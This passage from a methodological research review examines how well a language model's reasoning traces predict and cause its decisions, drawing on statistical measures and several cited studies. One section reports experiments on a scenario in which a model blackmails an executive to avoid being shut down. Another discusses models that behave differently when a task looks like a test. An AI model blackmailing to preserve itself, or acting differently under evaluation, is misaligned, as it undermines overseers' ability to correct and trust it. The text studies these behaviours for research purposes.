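None of the three designs protects against a coder who knows how the run ended. Suppose a code has no connection with the action on prompt 3, but many traces are borderline. If the coder knows the decision when classifying these traces, they might assign the code to 70% of the yes runs and 30% of the no runs. The code would then appear to remove 0.082 nats, all from the coder's knowledge of the decision. The data-processing inequality no longer applies, so a sufficiently biased code could appear to contain more information than the trace itself.

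Most traces announce the decision near the end, so hiding only the final answer is not enough. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a program to detect false statements from features of reasoning traces. The program first drops steps that announce the answer, such as those that begin "Final Answer:". *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a judge model to find "answer proposals", which are sentences containing an answer that the reasoning model could plausibly commit to and stop reasoning within a couple of sentences.

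That definition excludes hedged guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X", which suits a study of when models commit to an answer. It is too narrow for coding values, because a coder who reads "maybe I should tell my parents" already has a strong hint about the action. The researcher could remove such guesses too, or give coders only the first part of each trace, cut at the same length for all runs.

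If the model can continue from a supplied trace, the researcher can also code each trace once and score the code against newly sampled actions, which the coder can't have seen. This restores the limit on what a code can contain, though a decision stated in the trace would still help the coder.

Explanations that a model writes after its decision have the same problem as codes assigned by someone who has seen the decision, because the model's answer is already in its context when it writes. Codes based on these explanations may match the action closely and still be useless for predicting it.

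### Recognising an unusual answer

Ivanova and colleagues tested whether one can tell from a single trace that the model is about to give an unusual answer. The sibling question from the start of this report comes from their test. They ran Qwen3-32B at least 200 times on each question and kept the questions on which the less common answer made up 10–33% of runs. Most were everyday moral dilemmas, with a few science questions and puzzles. From each question they took 15 traces that led to the more common answer and 15 that led to the other, matched for length. They then used a classifier to label each trace as typical or unusual.

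This gave 1,830 traces from 61 questions for training, 1,290 from 43 for tuning and 1,590 from 53 for testing, with no question in more than one group. To see whether the methods worked in a new domain, they added 660 traces from 22 questions about physical common sense. They tested a word-frequency classifier, three kinds of probe on the model's activations, and GPT-5.2 reading the trace, with and without labelled examples.

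Each method's score was the share of unusual traces it labelled correctly multiplied by the share of typical traces it labelled correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Most methods scored between about 0.25 and 0.41. The best result on familiar questions was 0.26 above chance, equivalent to labelling roughly 71% of each group correctly. GPT-5.2 did better than the probes on these questions. Most methods barely exceeded chance in the new domain. The word-frequency classifier hardly changed because it was already at chance, scoring 0.246 on familiar questions and 0.241 on new ones.

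The researchers also tested whether unusual answers come from traces in which the model is less certain. They forced the model to answer after each sentence of a trace, and a classifier based on the entropy of those answers scored about 0.25.

The design controls well for the prompt, since the balanced sample makes the question useless for guessing the action. Matching for length removes another shortcut, but also any real information that length carries about the action. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the results may be weak because the difference between common and unusual reasoning is subtle, or because their methods are not powerful enough.

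But their task is harder than predicting the action. To label a trace as unusual, a classifier has to work out which answer the trace leads to and know which answer Qwen3-32B usually gives to that question. Someone who reads that the model is leaning towards keeping the sibling's secret can predict the action, but can't tell from this trace that 77% of runs end the other way. A reader who always identified the action but could only guess at random which answer was usual would score 0.25, the same as random guessing on the whole task. If the reader instead identified the usual answer correctly on 71% of questions, the score would be about 0.50, close to the best result in the study.

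GPT-5.2 also could not have reliably predicted Qwen3-32B's answers by giving its own. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 each dilemma 50 times, its answers did not agree closely with Qwen3-32B's usual answer.

Predicting the answer from the trace can be much easier. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), GPT-5 read traces from multiple-choice tests and identified the model's answer with over 90% accuracy. Many traces probably state the answer outright, so this result is weak evidence of how well a reader could predict it from only the earlier reasoning.

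The scores could therefore be near chance even if the traces contain a lot of information about the action. The researchers could find out whether they do by labelling the same traces by answer instead of by typicality. The sample is already balanced within each question, so any accuracy above 50% would come from the trace.

### Studies that code traces for values

Several recent studies code or grade moral reasoning, but mostly to answer other questions. *MoReBench* (2025) evaluates the quality of the reasoning in models' traces more than the decisions the models reach. It doesn't need to control for the prompt unless it makes claims about what the model will do. To show that better reasoning leads to different decisions, a researcher would have to compare good and bad traces on the same dilemma.

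*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorts models' moral explanations by the stages of moral development that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed for people. It reports that models uniformly write in the style of the most advanced stages, which appeal to general principles, and it questions whether these explanations are causally connected to the models' outputs. Even if they are, a label that applies to nearly every trace can't predict much. If 99% of the traces on each prompt have the label, knowing it removes at most 0.056 nats of uncertainty about the action. A finer code, such as which principle the model invokes, could vary more, and the study notes that models may differ on this.

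*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values that models say they hold with the values their responses express. Responses written without explicit reasoning were slightly closer to the stated values (average distance 0.169) than responses written with it (0.179). For benevolence and self-direction, which the models often endorsed, the match was close to that of a random baseline. These comparisons don't test whether a value expressed in a particular reasoning trace helps to predict how that run ends. That would require coding the trace and running the same scenario repeatedly.

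*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* comes closest to testing whether coded reasoning predicts decisions. It uses 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Models whose traces more often cited saving the most lives also saved the larger group more often. Correlations between rationales and decisions were generally stronger when models reasoned before deciding than when they explained their decisions afterwards.

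All the models faced the same dilemmas, so differences between dilemmas can't explain these correlations. But each data point is a model's average over many runs, so the correlations don't show that, for a given model and dilemma, the runs that cite the number of lives are the ones that save more people. Pooling one model's runs across dilemmas wouldn't show this either, because the rationales depend heavily on the prompt. Models cited consequences more when the groups differed in size and moral duties more when the groups were the same size.

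Some models' choices also varied very little between runs of the same prompt. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B scored 1.00, after rounding, for choosing the larger group. Its within-prompt entropy on the dilemmas with unequal groups must have been close to zero, so a code in its reasoning could hardly have improved the forecast.

The study sampled most models five times on each dilemma, so its data would allow a conditional regression for models whose decisions vary more. The regression would use only dilemmas on which a model's five decisions were mixed. A dilemma with an action rate of 0.9 would be excluded 59% of the time because all five decisions would be the same.

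## Scoring a predictor as a share of what was reachable

A gain of 0.03 nats from a set of codes is large if the traces hold 0.04 nats of information about the action and small if they hold 0.4. Kleinberg and colleagues faced a similar problem with theories of human behaviour, which often predict only slightly better than a guess. To find out whether the theories were poor or the behaviour was unpredictable, they divided each theory's improvement over a naive forecast by the largest improvement possible with the same information. They call the result the theory's completeness:

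completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − table's error)

The table has a row for each distinct situation in the data, and each row's forecast is the average outcome of earlier cases in that situation. With enough cases per row, the table's error approaches the lowest possible for any forecast based on the same information.

### Coin flips, lotteries and games

Kleinberg and colleagues paid people online to make up strings of eight coin flips that would look random. A theory then had to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The data contained 21,975 strings, an average of about 170 for each of the 128 possible sequences of the first seven flips.

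Always forecasting 50% gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The better of two leading theories, in which people avoid long runs of the same side, had an error of 0.2492, and the table had 0.2439. The theory therefore removes only 0.3% of the total error, but 13% of the error removable by knowing the first seven flips. The other 87% could be removed without new information. A decision tree that used features from the literature, such as the number of heads and how often the flips alternate, removed 93% of the removable error.

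Fudenberg and colleagues applied the ratio to 8,906 answers from students who put a cash value on lotteries with two possible outcomes. Using each lottery's average payout as the forecast gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, lowered it to 99.67, and prospect theory, which allows for distorted judgements of probability, lowered it to 67.38. The table's error was still 65.58, because students valued the same lottery differently and no forecast from the prizes and odds alone can predict those differences. Prospect theory was therefore 95% complete and expected utility theory 11%.

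Information about the person lowers the limit. When the researchers sorted students into three groups by their answers to other lotteries and gave each group its own rows in the table, the error fell to 55.45, although the set of students and lotteries was slightly different. A reasoning trace also lowers the limit for predictors that read it.

Completeness also depends on the choice of cases. A theory of how people play unfamiliar games was about two-thirds complete on two broad sets of games, but 97% complete on games where one option was much better than the rest against an opponent who chooses at random. A predictor of refusals could likewise score well on a test set of plainly harmful requests and much worse on borderline ones.

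### Completeness of a prompt-only predictor

For a language model, each row of the table is one exact prompt, its entry is the per-prompt rate, and the naive forecast is the base rate. Suppose a probe forecasts yes with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 on the four prompts of the running example, where the true rates are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Its expected log loss is 0.427 nats, so

completeness = (0.673 − 0.427) / (0.673 − 0.380) = 0.246 / 0.293 = 84%

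With the Brier score, the same probe is (0.240 − 0.135)/(0.240 − 0.125) = 91% complete. With accuracy it is 100% complete, because its guess on every prompt is the best available. Log loss gives the lowest figure mainly because of prompt 1, where the model never says yes and a forecast of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.105 nats.

A poorly estimated table makes the probe look better than it is. With ten reference runs per prompt, the table's log loss is 0.423 nats, and the probe's completeness rises from 84% to 98%. With fewer runs, completeness could exceed 100%.

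### Noise ceilings in neuroscience

Neuroscientists build models that predict brain activity from what a person sees or hears, but the brain responds somewhat differently each time the same stimulus appears. By repeating the stimulus, they can measure how much of the response is reproducible. That is the most any model of the stimulus could explain, and they call it the noise ceiling.

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used language models' activations to predict brain activity in three people who listened to podcast stories in a scanner. The people heard one test story ten times, and the researchers averaged the responses. The highest correlation that a model can have with such an average is

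ceiling = 1 / √(1 + noise/(N × signal))

where signal is the variance of the reproducible response, noise is the variance between repetitions, and N is the number of repetitions. Dividing a model's actual correlation by this ceiling gives its normalised score.

In the four-prompt example, the signal is the variance of the rates across prompts, 0.115, and the noise is the average variance within a prompt, 0.125. The ceiling on correlation is 0.69 for predicting single runs and 0.95 for predicting frequencies over ten runs. The model's behaviour is equally variable in both cases, but averaging over ten runs removes most of the noise from the target. A correlation of 0.65 would therefore be close to the ceiling for single runs but far below it for ten-run frequencies.

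Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) compared five common methods neuroscientists use to estimate the ceiling in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. They used mathematical analysis, simulated recordings and three real datasets, though the true ceiling was known only in the simulations. Two of the methods apply to averaged responses. One splits the repetitions into halves, correlates the averages of the two halves, and corrects for each half having fewer repetitions than the full set. The other subtracts the estimated noise from the variance of the average, much like the correction for several actions per trace described earlier.

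If the reproducible response is the same in every repetition, both methods are accurate for long recordings. For weak signals in short recordings, they give values that are too high because they replace negative variance estimates with zero, which removes errors in only one direction. If the response changes between repetitions, for example because each comes from a different person, both give values that are too low by an amount proportional to 1/N.

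The other three methods estimate the ceiling for single responses. Correlating each response with the average of the others gives an estimate that is too low. Including the response in its own average usually makes the estimate too high, for the same reason that counting a run in its own rate does. But when responses differ between repetitions, this estimate can also fall below the true ceiling. The third method trains a model to predict each recording from the others and extrapolates to unlimited repetitions. Its estimates also tend to be too low, which Maier and colleagues suggest may explain why published models often score above their supposed ceiling.

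When only a lower bound on the ceiling is known, they recommend reporting an interval. If a model's correlation is 0.3 and the ceiling is at least 0.5, the normalised score lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

Researchers who study language models have an easier task because they can run one model on one prompt under fixed settings as often as they like, so every repetition has the same true rate.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

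A related ratio measures whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. In the procedure of Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model might first judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer, and then predicts what the first model will say about a similar patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

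NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, an NSG of 11% to 37%. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, so the explanations removed 36% of the errors.

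The denominator of NSG is the distance from the predictor's initial accuracy to perfect accuracy, which no predictor can reliably reach if the model's answers to the same prompt vary. In the four-prompt example, the best possible accuracy is 80%. An explanation that raised a predictor's accuracy from 60% to 80% would have produced the largest possible gain, but its NSG would be only 0.2/0.4 = 50%. The main experiment recorded one answer per question, so it could not distinguish bad explanations from unpredictable behaviour.

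Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly on each prompt and calculated the score of an oracle that always predicts the most common answer to that prompt. That score is the accuracy ceiling for predictors that see only the prompt.

| Model | Measured NSG | NSG of the oracle | Share of the reachable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

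The last column is the first figure divided by the second, which is the same as replacing perfect accuracy in the formula with the oracle's accuracy. The two models have almost the same NSG, but Qwen3-32B's explanations achieve a larger share of the reachable gain. Both models' explanations achieve less than half of it, which supports the researchers' conclusion that random variation is not the main reason for the low scores.

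Randomness may matter more for another of their results. They call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in 7.4% of cases for Qwen3-32B and 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. The figures in the table imply that about 6% of Qwen3-32B's recorded answers, and 3% of Gemma's, differed from the model's most common answer to the same question. In some of the "misleading" cases, the predictors may have been right about the model's most common answer.

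Across the seven datasets, NSG was highest for diabetes diagnosis, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. A separate ceiling for each dataset would show how much of this difference comes from less consistent answers.

### Explanations from a different run

Suppose the model answers question x and gives explanation e, and then answers a different question x′ in a separate run. Once both questions are fixed, the random draws in the first run have no effect on those in the second. If A′ is the second answer, then

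P(A′ = yes | x, x′, e) = P(A′ = yes | x′) = p(x′)

So the explanation e can't improve on the true rate p(x′), and it can help only someone who doesn't know that rate. The expected log loss of any forecast made from e is at least H(A′|X′), by the same proof that applies to prompt-only predictors.

For example, suppose the model diagnoses the second patient with heart disease in 70% of runs. An observer who doesn't know the rate forecasts 50% and has an expected log loss of 0.693 nats. An explanation that reveals how much weight the model gives to age might move the forecast to 70% and lower the expected loss to 0.611 nats. But nothing written about the first patient can identify the 30% of runs in which the model will not diagnose the second with heart disease.

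A predictor that sees the reasoning from the run it is predicting can do better than one that knows only the prompt's exact action rate. On prompt 3, knowing the exact rate gives a loss of 0.693 nats, and seeing the run's own trace lowers it to 0.199. The independence argument doesn't apply there because the action depends on the text that came before it. The argument would also fail if the model answered both patients' questions in one conversation, since the first explanation would then be part of the second prompt.

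The gains were smaller when Mayne and colleagues gave predictors the Qwen 3 models' reasoning traces instead of their explanations. The traces were on average five times as long as the explanations, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find. They came from the run on the original question, so the result doesn't measure how well a trace predicts the action in its own run.

### Gains that depend on the baseline

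If an explanation from another run adds nothing once the true rate is known, better predictors should benefit less from such explanations. The five predictors fit this pattern. With explanations, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern with reworded yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge model and 15 for a stronger one.

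Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' mistaken assumptions. When the first model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17–39% of cases without the explanation and 12–20% with it. An explanation from a different company's model that had given the same answer provided most of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Only the difference between the two is evidence that a model's explanation contains something an outsider could not have written.

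Training can also raise the baseline. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to state rules for when it refuses requests, then trained it to make its rules and behaviour agree. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted Llama's refusals on 400 borderline requests, with and without the rules. When training changed only the rules, NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81. When it changed only the behaviour, NSG fell to −0.29, even though Llama became easier to predict without the rules, with accuracy rising from 73.0% to 78.5%.

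The published figures imply that accuracy with the rules also rose slightly, from about 71% to 72%, but NSG fell because the baseline improved more. Pres and colleagues point out that the measure assumes behaviour stays fixed and only the explanations change.

Predictors may also make little use of the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. But predictors given only the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations changed few predictions.

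Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" made the hidden class name the best-scoring "explanation", although it reveals only what Class_1 means and nothing about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues used predictors with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning, so stronger models may use explanations better, but they may also predict better without them.

These predictors in effect used only the prompt and good prior knowledge. A researcher who also knows the per-prompt rates can tell how much an explanation could still have improved the predictions.

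### A scale with three fixed points

To score any predictor of a model's actions as a share of what was reachable, a researcher needs the log loss of three forecasts: the base rate, the per-prompt rates, and the action's exact probability given the full trace. The third loss is the final-draw noise.

In the running example, the first two are 0.673 and 0.380 nats. For the third, we use the traces already described for prompts 3 and 4, and assume that on prompt 2 a quarter of the traces lead to yes 80% of the time and the rest never do. The third quantity, the final-draw noise, then averages 0.143 nats over the four prompts. The prompt accounts for 0.293 nats of the original uncertainty and the trace for another 0.236.

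| Forecast based on | Log loss (nats) | Share of the gain from the prompt | Share of the gain from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.673 | 0% | – |
| Probe on the prompt | 0.427 | 84% | – |
| Per-prompt rates | 0.380 | 100% | 0% |
| Rates and codes | 0.321 | 100% | 25% |
| Full trace | 0.143 | 100% | 100% |

The predictor with codes in the fourth row is hypothetical. It achieves (0.673 − 0.321)/(0.673 − 0.143) = 66% of the possible gain from base rate to full trace. The rates alone achieve 55%, so the codes capture only a quarter of what the traces add to the rates.

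The second share is meaningful only for predictors that start from the rates. A predictor that uses traces without access to the rates could have a log loss above 0.380 nats and still capture information about individual runs.

### Ratios with small denominators

When the reachable gain is small, a small error in estimating it changes the ratio a lot. Fudenberg and colleagues repeated their coin-flip analysis on random parts of the data. The last column below applies their ratio to each result, with the theory's error held at 0.2492.

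| Share of the data | Table's error | Completeness of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2592 | −9% |
| 20% | 0.2504 | −200% |
| 30% | 0.2479 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.2458 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.2441 | 14% |

With little data, the table does worse than always forecasting 50%, so the denominator is negative and the ratio is meaningless. Even the final 14% is uncertain, because the theory's improvement of 0.0008 has a standard error of 0.0007. That error alone amounts to 12 percentage points of completeness.

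Brain researchers have the same difficulty with voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. Noise pushed the normalised scores of some voxels above 1, so Antonello and colleagues raised every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25. This keeps a few noisy voxels from dominating the average, but it understates the scores of voxels whose true ceiling is below 0.25.

For language models, the share is most sensitive to error where behaviour is most consistent. If the within-prompt entropy is 0.06 nats, as in the short questions that Graham and colleagues asked, an error of 0.01 nats in the gain from codes changes the codes' share of that entropy by 17 percentage points. At 0.380 nats, the same error changes the share by 3 points. A researcher should therefore report the gain and the reachable gain in nats next to any ratio, and compute the ratio's confidence interval by resampling whole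 prompts. If the interval for the reachable gain includes zero, it is better to leave the ratio out.

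## Whether reasoning that predicts the action also causes it

When Qwen3-8B considers whether to interview a job applicant and writes "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejects the applicant 99% of the time. But *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this sentence, though it predicts the decision well, has almost no effect on it, because the text before it has already settled the answer.

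Most sentences in the reasoning fall between merely announcing the action and giving a reason that changes the outcome. A large reasoning share, or a large gain from a code, doesn't show where in that range the sentences fall.

### The whole trace and one kind of content

When the trace as a whole predicts the answer, it also causes it. The model computes the probabilities of its answer from the prompt and the trace alone, so the probability of yes after a given trace is the same whether the model wrote that trace or a researcher pasted it in. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) expresses this structure as the probability of the trace given the question, multiplied by the probability of the answer given both. On prompt 3, replacing a trace that favours yes with one that favours no changes the odds of yes.

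This claim is true but weak, since it also holds for a trace that only records a coin toss. The entropy split can't establish the much stronger claim that a particular kind of content, such as appeals to honesty, affects which action the model takes.

In the earlier example, 77% of the runs with an appeal to honesty end in yes, against 23% of the others. Perhaps the appeal comes first and pushes the model towards yes. Or perhaps an early sentence tips the model towards yes, and the model then mentions honesty because it suits the answer. The observed data are identical, but the two explanations differ about what would happen if a researcher added the appeal to some traces at random and kept it out of the rest:

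| | Observed | Randomised, if appeals cause the leaning | Randomised, if appeals report the leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of yes with the appeal | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Rate of yes without it | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Entropy removed (nats) | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0 |

The code's predictive share of the within-prompt entropy is 22% in both cases. Its causal share is the fraction of that entropy that would be removed if the researcher assigned the code at random, which is 22% in the first case and zero in the second. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) makes the general point that different causal structures can produce the same observations, and that researchers can distinguish them by intervening.

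A code may also predict the action because other text that appears with the coded feature affects it. Suppose that whenever the model appeals to honesty, it also says that the parents will find out anyway, and only the second remark affects the action. The honesty code then predicts the action as well as a code for that remark would. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) states that when researchers can randomise only whole texts, they can avoid this problem only if any other content that affects the response is unrelated to the coded feature. Arguments rarely meet that condition, because reasons for the same conclusion tend to appear together.

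The predictive share can also understate how much the reasoning affects the action. If every trace on a prompt appeals to honesty, a code for that appeal removes no entropy from the action, yet deleting the appeals might reverse every decision. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that conditional mutual information, the quantity behind the reasoning share, is not a suitable general measure of causal strength. In one of its examples, a measure of this type is zero where the causal strength should be one bit.

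### Leanings that form before the stated reasons

Cox and colleagues tested whether the leanings their probes detected before any reasoning also influenced the model's answer. When they shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction while it wrote, the model changed its answer. When steered towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes made up false premises that supported the answer, and sometimes stated true premises from which the answer didn't follow. Often the premises were false and the answer didn't follow from them either. In those runs, the stated reasons can't have produced the answer.

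A leaning toward one action that exists before the first reasoning token is already part of the per-prompt rate, so it can't explain why two ordinary runs on the same prompt end differently. To explain that difference, the leaning has to come from tokens the model sampled earlier in the trace. Okcu and colleagues found that the model's preferred move usually settled long before it appeared in the text, which is consistent with earlier sentences determining the choice and later ones restating it.

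### Removing self-preservation from blackmail traces

Macar and colleagues looked for the sentences in a model's reasoning that affect what it does, using a scenario published by Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is about to wipe Alex and is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the wipe. Its reasoning often includes statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which could suggest that a wish to survive drives the blackmail.

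The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models. They cut each trace before every sentence in turn and sampled 100 continuations from each cut. A judge model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The researchers measured a sentence's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of outcomes when the model wrote something different in its place and the distribution when the sentence was present.

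By this measure, all types of sentences seemed about equally important. But a model often repeats a deleted idea a few sentences later, so deleting the sentence once doesn't remove the idea.

Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the deleted content stopped reappearing. After each new continuation, a program found the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the similarity was above a threshold, they cut the trace at that sentence and sampled again. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. The researchers then recalculated each sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar reappeared.

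Removing self-preservation statements barely changed the outcomes, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If the model were choosing between two actions at near-even odds, that would shift the probability of each by 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned an action, such as sending an email that threatens to reveal the affair, had a larger effect.

The result for plans is less secure than the result for self-preservation, because the last step selects continuations by what the model wrote after the cut. A continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail, whether or not writing the plan causes the blackmail. On prompt 3, if the leaning formed only after the cut, keeping just the continuations without an appeal to honesty would lower the rate of yes from 0.50 to 0.23 even if the appeals had no effect. This kind of selection usually exaggerates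 an effect, so it can't easily explain the near-zero result for self-preservation. Inserting self-preservation statements into traces also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

None of this rules out a motive that the model doesn't write down, and Macar and colleagues say their null result is not definitive evidence about self-preservation. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add Python type hints more often when a task looked like a test. Resampling removed every detected statement about being tested, but the rate of type hints was still 7 percentage points higher on test-like tasks than on ordinary ones, and 65 points higher in a smaller replication with another model. However, this gap is between prompts, so the per-prompt rates would already include it.

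For models without such training, the evidence is mixed on whether statements about being tested affect behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that these statements had little causal effect on open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that the statements were correlated with safer behaviour across models and caused more refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5, on one benchmark. Such statements may therefore affect behaviour in some models and not in others.

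### Why handwritten edits had smaller effects

Many researchers test the effect of a model's reasoning by inserting their own sentences into it. Macar and colleagues compared this with inserting sentences that the model might have written at that point. They chose six kinds of sentence that might discourage blackmail or leaking private information, such as doubts, ethical concerns and alternative options. They resampled the model's next sentence many times and kept the versions with the intended meaning. For comparison, they inserted handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences that the same model had written elsewhere.

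The last three types had effects clustered near zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. Sentences from outside often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or soon returned to its earlier reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. An experiment that used only handwritten sentences would have suggested that doubts and ethical concerns hardly matter.

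The pattern was different in mathematics, where 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of resampled ones had no visible effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

Resampling also controls for earlier leanings. All the candidate sentences follow the same text, so a difference between their outcomes can't come from anything before them. The difference can still come from other features of the sentences, since a sentence that expresses doubt may also introduce a new plan.

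### Small steps in a hiring decision

For their study of job applicants, Macar and colleagues needed prompts on which the model's answer varied, so they ran Qwen3-8B 100 times on each prompt and chose eight résumés with mixed answers. The model recommended an interview for these résumés 46.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points. The average within-prompt entropy must therefore have been about 0.65 nats, close to the maximum.

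They then sampled 500 traces for each résumé and each of four versions of the applicant's name. They drew one continuation from every sentence of every trace, rather than many continuations from a few traces, and grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé. The effect of a cluster was the average change in the rate of yes answers when the model wrote a sentence from that cluster. This is the average step in the action's probability along the trace, as described earlier, but with the sign of each step kept.

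On all eight résumés, the rate of yes answers rose by 1.2 to 7.5 points when the model wrote that the question was whether to interview the applicant, perhaps because this sentence distinguished interviewing from hiring. On one résumé, noting that the applicant spoke English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points. These effects are among the largest in the study, but even a 7.5-point change accounts for only about 2% of the variance of an evenly split decision. The sentence that announces a rejection has a much smaller effect on the decision than these sentences do, although it predicts the decision much better.

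The direction of an effect could also depend on the wording or the résumé. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the rate by 2.7 points on one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points on four others, though a coder would probably give both sentences the same label.

The study also used a regression on which clusters appeared in each trace. On average, the clusters accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of White men. Readers could mistake this predictive share for a causal one, but the regression involved no resampling. If one of the clusters contained announcements of the decision, the regression would attribute much of the difference to that cluster even though it caused none of it.

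### Moving reasoning to another prompt

Transplanting a reasoning trace onto a different prompt tests the influence of the trace as a whole. In a grid world, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the opening part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move, then forced an immediate answer. With 90% of the other trace included, the model's top move matched the reasoning in 68.9% of 396 pairs, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and reasoning came from the same decision.

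The model usually followed transplanted reasoning even when the prompt described a different situation. But most of those traces had already named a move, so the model may have copied it. With only the first tenth of a trace, the probability of the move that the full trace ended in was still about 0.6. This is surprising because the eventual move averaged only 0.35 that early in ordinary runs. The model favours moving right when forced to answer without reasoning, so the early result could partly reflect how many of the transplanted traces ended in that move.

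Okcu and colleagues also changed the forced answer by adding one sentence asserting that the second most likely move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where its most likely move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was 0.95 or above. Handwritten sentences had a much smaller effect in the blackmail experiments, probably because those models could continue reasoning and recover, which a forced answer doesn't allow.

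In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) moved traces between models instead. They used questions that had each been answered by 100 people, such as whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a short text. Seven models each read the traces of all seven, which gave 49 pairings. The researchers then split the variance of the results into a part due to the model that wrote the trace, a part due to the model that read it, and a remainder.

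The source of the trace explained about 99% of the variance in accuracy between pairings. Each data point is one pairing's accuracy over more than 1,500 questions. On one of the three question sets, the seven models' accuracies with their own traces ranged only from 61% to 69%. The source could explain 99% of such differences even if each model's answer to a given question never changed between runs. Within-prompt entropy would then be zero, so the 99% is not a share of it.

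Much of the 99% also seems to come from the trace's conclusion. On the same question set, the source explained 4% of the variance when the models had read half of each trace, 65% when they had read nine-tenths and 99.5% when they had read all of it. Chen and colleagues attribute the late jump to the explicit conclusions that usually end the traces.

The source explained much less of how the models spread probability over the answers. It accounted for 8.7% of the variance in the distance from the human answers and 13.1% of the variance in how well the ranking of the options matched the human one. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning determines the top answer while the model's own tendencies shape the rest. But they calculated probabilities by dividing each option's raw score by the sum of the scores. Scores of 20, 15 and 12 would become 43%, 32% and 26%, while ordinary sampling at temperature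 1 would choose the first option 99% of the time. Their result is therefore little evidence about the final-draw noise.

In a third transplant, Macar and colleagues kept the model and the question the same and changed only whether the prompt included a hint. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. For each of 40 questions, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added longer and longer parts of that trace to the question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The hinted answer became steadily more common as they added more of the trace, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Any trace that ends in a given answer will tend to show such a rise, so the test doesn't isolate the hint's effect. But the gradual rise does suggest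 that a trace's influence can be spread over so many sentences that no single code would capture it.

### Text the model would not have written

One objection to all these transplants is that the model receives text it would never have written in that context. If it detects this, its behavior may reveal little about ordinary runs.

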